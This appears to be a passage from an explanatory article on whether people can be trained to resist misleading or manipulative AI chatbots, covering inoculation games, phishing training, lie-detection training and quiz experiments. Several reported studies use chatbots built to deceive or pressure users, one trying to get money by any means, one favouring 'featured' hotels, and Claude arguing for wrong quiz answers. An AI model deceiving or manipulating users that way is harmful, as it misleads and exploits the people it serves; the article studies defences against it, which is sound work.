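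People tend to think that biases affect others more than themselves, a tendency that Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named the "bias blind spot". West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people with greater cognitive ability had this blind spot too, and if anything a slightly larger one. People have a similar illusion about advertising, which they think sways others more than themselves. An intelligent person may therefore be harder to mislead than average but still overestimate how safe she is.

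### Are sophisticated users more exposed?

Maynard speculates that, contrary to the usual assumption, sophisticated users may be more vulnerable to AI than others. He calls this the "intelligent user trap" and stresses that nobody has tested it directly. His reasoning has several steps, some better supported than others.

Maynard begins with exposure. A researcher who uses AI to plan experiments, summarise papers and fix code reads far more of its output than someone who only uses it to check the weather, and may come to treat its suggestions as part of her own thinking. She should also see more of its mistakes, as Maynard acknowledges. The wrong-assistant experiments suggest that the outcome depends on feedback. Without it, repeated conversations did not consistently make people more trusting or more careful, though five short conversations are a poor test of what years of daily use would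 do. A programmer finds out quickly when code crashes, but may never learn that the AI's summary of a paper left out the main objection.

Overconfidence may also make people easier to mislead, because a user who is sure she would notice a misleading answer may not bother to check. The blind spot makes this plausible, but the studies of AI advice don't clearly support it. Pathologists who were confident in their unaided judgement relied on the AI less, but pathologists who felt surest while using it relied on it more, perhaps because its agreement reassured them. Students who were confident of a right answer were harder to talk out of it. However, these studies measured only confidence in answers, which is different from confidence that one can't be fooled.

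Maynard also suggests that experts may watch for the wrong errors. The programmer in his example catches an invented function name but doesn't notice that the AI has shaped how she sees the problem. This step of his argument has the best support. Checking the AI's sources misled the dermatologists when a source seemed to fit a wrong answer. But this shows only that an expert's checks can fail. The study had no laypeople for comparison, and a layperson who couldn't follow the sources might have done worse.

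His last step, which relies on Kahan, is that clever people are better at justifying whatever the AI has led them to believe. Apart from the doubtful replications, the problem is that skill at defending existing beliefs should make someone harder to persuade in the first place, because the belief she defends at the start of the conversation is her own. Her skill would help the AI only after she had changed her mind, or if the AI influenced her so gradually that she never noticed a challenge. The developer who reasoned his way into treating a character as a person fits this step well, but he is only one case, and people with no technical training also find reasons to believe what they want to.

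The speculation can be consistent with Maynard's view that strong knowledge of a subject protects people, because a person could be safe on one subject and exposed on another. An engineer may be hard to mislead about bridges but, because she is used to being right, unusually easy to mislead about nutrition. Researchers could test this by asking engineers and nutritionists how likely they think a chatbot is to fool them, then giving both groups the same mix of true and false advice on both subjects.

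## Can people be trained to resist?

Nobody can be an expert on every subject a chatbot might discuss, so a short course that taught people to resist misleading messages in general would be very useful. Researchers have tested many such courses, but the results are easy to misread because people who become more suspicious of everything also reject more falsehoods.

### Skill and suspicion

Suppose people judge 100 sound messages and 100 unsound ones before taking a course, and do the same again afterwards.

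| | Sound messages accepted | Unsound messages accepted | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 80 | 50 | 65% | 0.84 |
| After a course that makes people suspicious | 60 | 30 | 65% | 0.78 |
| After a course that makes people discerning | 80 | 30 | 75% | 1.37 |

Both courses cut the number of unsound messages people accept from 50 to 30. The courses would therefore look equally good in a study that tested only unsound messages.

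The last column comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of research on wartime radar operators, as Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, explains. The theory assumes that each message feels more or less believable, and that a person accepts those above some cut-off. Sound messages feel more believable on average, but the two kinds overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

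d′ = z(share of sound messages accepted) − z(share of unsound messages accepted)

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.52 for 30%. Someone with a d′ of 0 can't tell sound messages from unsound ones at all. The suspicious group raised their cut-off but got no better at telling the messages apart, and their d′ fell slightly.

Whether suspicion helps depends on how many messages are unsound. If 900 out of 1,000 messages are sound, the suspicious group rejects 180 more sound messages than before, but only 20 more unsound ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025) also found in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* that people judging news already tend to be too doubtful. But suspicion would help people against a chatbot like the one described earlier, which argued for conspiracy theories with claims that were nearly 90% false.

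### Inoculation

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as the body does to a virus. He was interested in beliefs that people have no practice defending because hardly anyone disputes them. An inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened version of the misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it. In the classical theory, the sense of threat motivates people to defend themselves, and the weakened argument teaches them how.

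Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested whether people can be trained to resist a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. People who read only the petition lowered their estimate of the share of scientists who agree, from 84% to 80%. People who read an inoculating message before the petition raised their estimate from 85% to 92%.

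That message dealt with a single argument, and an LLM can produce new arguments faster than anyone can write replies to them. Other inoculations therefore teach people to recognise techniques. In the online game *Bad News*, which more than a million people have played, players gain followers by spreading misinformation and learn six techniques for doing so, such as impersonating someone, stirring up outrage and inventing a conspiracy.

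Early tests of the Bad News game were encouraging. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) found that players became better at spotting the techniques in 18 fake headlines, and more confident. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, the experiment also included three true posts, which *Good News about Bad News* left out. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed this and other experiments in 2023, they found that the game had mostly made people more suspicious of all news, true or false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a similar result from a new experiment.

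One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, in which players became more discerning. But all of them judged one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so they may have improved only because the second set was easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian adults and swapped the sets for about half of them. The game had no detectable effect on discernment or suspicion. Each set contained only two true headlines, though, so the test of discernment was crude.

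Two larger analyses reached opposite conclusions:

- Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Games and videos both improved discernment without making people more suspicious.
- *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more suspicious but no more discerning.

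Stafford points out that the favourable analysis uses only data from the research group that developed these inoculations, so a flaw common to the group's experiments would affect the overall result. For instance, if the false headlines all used the techniques that a game teaches and the true ones didn't, players could do well just by spotting the techniques. Outside an experiment, true stories also use emotional language. And a chatbot that calmly lists 37 claims about tax policy may use none of the six techniques, even if a third of the claims are wrong.

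### Teaching tactics without breeding doubt

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach people about persuasion without making them doubt everything. They used an LLM to identify persuasive tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, and sorted them into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. But a true health warning may also quote a doctor and frighten people, so the lesson included a reminder that a persuasive tactic doesn't make a claim false.

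In an experiment with 749 American adults, some took this lesson and others did not. Everyone then rated seven true claims and 13 false ones, and an LLM had written all the false ones. The average gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider on a seven-point scale among people who took the lesson, a difference that could be due to chance. For claims on topics unfamiliar to participants, the gap was 0.42 points wider (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). For claims on familiar topics, it was nearly the same in both groups. The lesson did not change belief in the true claims.

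By another measure, the chance that someone would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%. If believability follows bell curves, this means d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.2, roughly a third of the improvement in the invented example.

The reminder may be important. Guo and colleagues gave the same lesson to language models. Without the reminder, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowered its ratings of true claims but not of false ones.

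### How quickly inoculation wears off

Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month after inoculation. Immediately after the climate message, inoculated people's estimates were 0.74 standard deviations higher than a control group's. The difference fell to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The *Bad News* game had a similar initial effect, 0.78, but by the ninth day it had fallen to 0.24 and could have been due to chance. Some videos still had an effect after a month.

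People's memory of an inoculation predicted how long its effect lasted better than their motivation did. Repeating the climate message after about a week improved people's memory of it but not their motivation. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier study in which the benefits of a 15-minute game were gone after two months, but lasted for three months among people who were tested repeatedly. The tests probably helped them remember what they had learned.

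The game results measure only how much people distrusted misleading posts. They show how quickly that distrust fades, but a skill may fade at a different rate.

### Fifteen minutes as a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a training exercise against chatbots. In their game, LLMimic, players act as an LLM in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate model answers to questions, and then choose whichever of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. The game takes about 15 minutes, includes examples of manipulation, and requires players to produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

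The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then used one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money out of people by any means, and the third recommended hotels while favouring "featured" ones.

Players had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). Of those who watched the video, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot designed only to get their money. Odds 42% lower would reduce that to about 22%. But participants knew that no real money would change hands. They also met the chatbot right after the game, so nobody knows how long the protection lasts.

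Fan and colleagues couldn't identify why the game worked. Players rated their understanding of AI higher than the video group did, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, and it didn't predict how easily people were persuaded either. The game may have acted partly as a warning, since it showed people how LLMs persuade shortly before one tried to persuade them. As described earlier, a brief warning alone can halve a chatbot's influence.

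The game seems to have made people resist the charity as well as the malicious chatbot. Among those who agreed to pay, there were hints that players could tell the two apart. They offered the charity more than the video group did ($72 against $63) and the malicious chatbot less ($43 against $61). But these averages come from few people, and the game may have changed who agreed to pay.

### Phishing training at work

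Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their staff fake ones and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. These exercises show how training works on busy people who didn't volunteer for a study.

The most careful trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisation sent fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. It randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message if they clicked. On average, the training groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of people clicked on a notice to reset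 their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about the holiday policy.

People saw the advice only if they clicked, which limited its reach. If a third of the staff in the training groups had seen a training page by the time an average email arrived, the training would have cut failures among those people by about 5 percentage points (1.7 ÷ ⅓). Most people who saw a page hardly read it. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions.

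People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, while those who finished several static ones were more likely to fail. Since people chose whether to finish, the lessons may not have caused either difference. The compulsory annual security course had no clear benefit either, because staff who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it almost a year before.

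*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that such training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller follow-up in which training worked no better than emails warning staff that failing again would have consequences, so the benefit may have come mostly from the reminder.

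In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees. Everyone who clicked saw a page of advice, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the click. After accounting for some people always being more likely to click, the researchers estimated that the two together raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, possibly because people learned that clicking did them no harm. The effect largely disappeared when the page explained how the email had played on emotions or mental shortcuts, or encouraged people to report such emails.

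Lain and colleagues had more success with a shared defence than with relying on each person to protect themselves. The company let employees report suspicious emails and pooled the reports, which revealed new attacks quickly. Employees kept reporting throughout the study. This would be harder for chatbot users to copy, because each sees a different conversation.

### Does looking inward help?

Some people claim that meditation or other introspective training protects against manipulation by AI. They argue that someone who notices a feeling as it arises, such as pleasure at a compliment, can ask where it came from before acting on it. They concede that strong emotions can overwhelm even a skilled meditator.

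Some related evidence comes from phishing. Hydari and colleagues list a 2017 experiment by Jensen and others, with 355 participants, in which "mindfulness" training made people less likely to fall for a phishing email ten days later. But this training taught people to pause and consider what a message was asking them to do, which is very different from months of meditation. An email that asks for a password is also easier to question than a friendly conversation.

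Introspection might help against flattery or growing attachment, which people can feel. It would do less against a calmly stated false statistic, because believing it feels the same as believing a true one. A proper test would randomly assign people to a meditation course or some other class, then measure how well they could tell an accurate chatbot from a misleading one.

### Training people to detect lies

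Hauch, Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016) and found that training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Trained people recognised more lies but hardly any more truths. If training had only made them more suspicious, they would have become worse at recognising truths. Training worked best when it concentrated on what people said rather than on their faces or voices.

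Teaching people to watch faces for signs of lying can backfire. Stanley and Webster (2019), in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, trained older adults to recognise these signs. The adults got better at recognising them but worse at detecting lies, while an untrained group improved with practice.

Teaching people the signs of lying does little to help them catch lies, because the real signs are too weak to be of much use. People tend to name the wrong signs when asked, but *Why do lie-catchers fail?* found that their actual judgements rarely rely on those signs.

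People do seem to detect lies better when they consider only how detailed a statement is. In the nine studies in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023), people who used this rule could tell lies from truths, while those who relied on intuition did no better than chance. The gains were modest. In one of the studies, accuracy was 66% with the rule and 59% when people considered several signs, according to *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*.

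But an LLM can add detail to a false account as easily as to a true one, so the rule wouldn't work on a chatbot.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They then have an independent opinion to compare with the AI's, and they can't convince themselves that they would have given the same answer anyway.

Suppose a person answers 100 two-choice questions before seeing an AI's answers. She gets 70 right, the AI gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 34 questions, with the AI right on 27 and the person right on seven. If she checked only the disagreements, she would catch seven of the AI's ten mistakes by looking up about a third of the answers. Answering first shows her which questions to check, so it is of little use if she can't check them. In that case she would do better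 to follow the AI, which is right in nearly four out of five disagreements.

Deciding before seeing the AI's view is not enough by itself to prevent persuasion. The dermatologists in the study described earlier answered every question before they saw the LLM's advice, and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the LLM was wrong. Most experiments on persuasive chatbots also ask people for their opinion first, and the chatbots still change it. These studies had no comparison group that saw the AI's view without deciding first, so they don't show how much deciding first helped.

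### Learning from the software's mistakes

People can also learn from the chatbot itself. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this with a ten-question quiz. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a person or the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, at random. Quiz takers knew that the persuader might not be helpful, and they earned money for correct answers.

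| | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | 35.4% | 45.7% |

Claude was more persuasive overall, but its advantage, about 13 percentage points on the first question, shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, on which the share of people who followed it fell by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right answer, the share fell by only 0.45 points per question, which could have been chance. If those trends were steady, d′ rose from roughly 1.25 on the first question to 1.4 on the last, so people were becoming a little more discerning as well as more suspicious.

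Liu and colleagues also looked at people who remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and so had probably noticed that it was misleading them. People went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Noticing that a human persuader was misleading them made no significant difference. These comparisons were exploratory, and some of the drop may have come from other changes as the quiz went on.

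This seems to conflict with the experiments on the assistant that was always wrong, where people who never saw the correct answers grew no warier. But without help, the participants in those experiments did no better than guessing. People who took Liu and colleagues' quiz without help got 70% right, so participants in that study knew enough to notice some of the errors themselves.

Feedback has worked less well as general training. Hauch and colleagues found that it had only small effects on lie detection, and in the analysis of 30 misinformation experiments it had no significant effect on discernment. People in such studies usually judge many unrelated speakers or headlines, so learning that one was false tells them little about the next. Someone who keeps using the same chatbot, however, can learn something about that particular source. In the misinformation analysis, paying people for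 correct answers did improve discernment, which suggests that some people could already judge better but don't usually make the effort.

A course could use this by having people question a chatbot about their own job or home town, where they would recognise its mistakes. The exercise would teach them that a chatbot can sound sure when it is wrong but, as with the recipes described earlier, it wouldn't teach them whether the chatbot is slanted on subjects they can't check.
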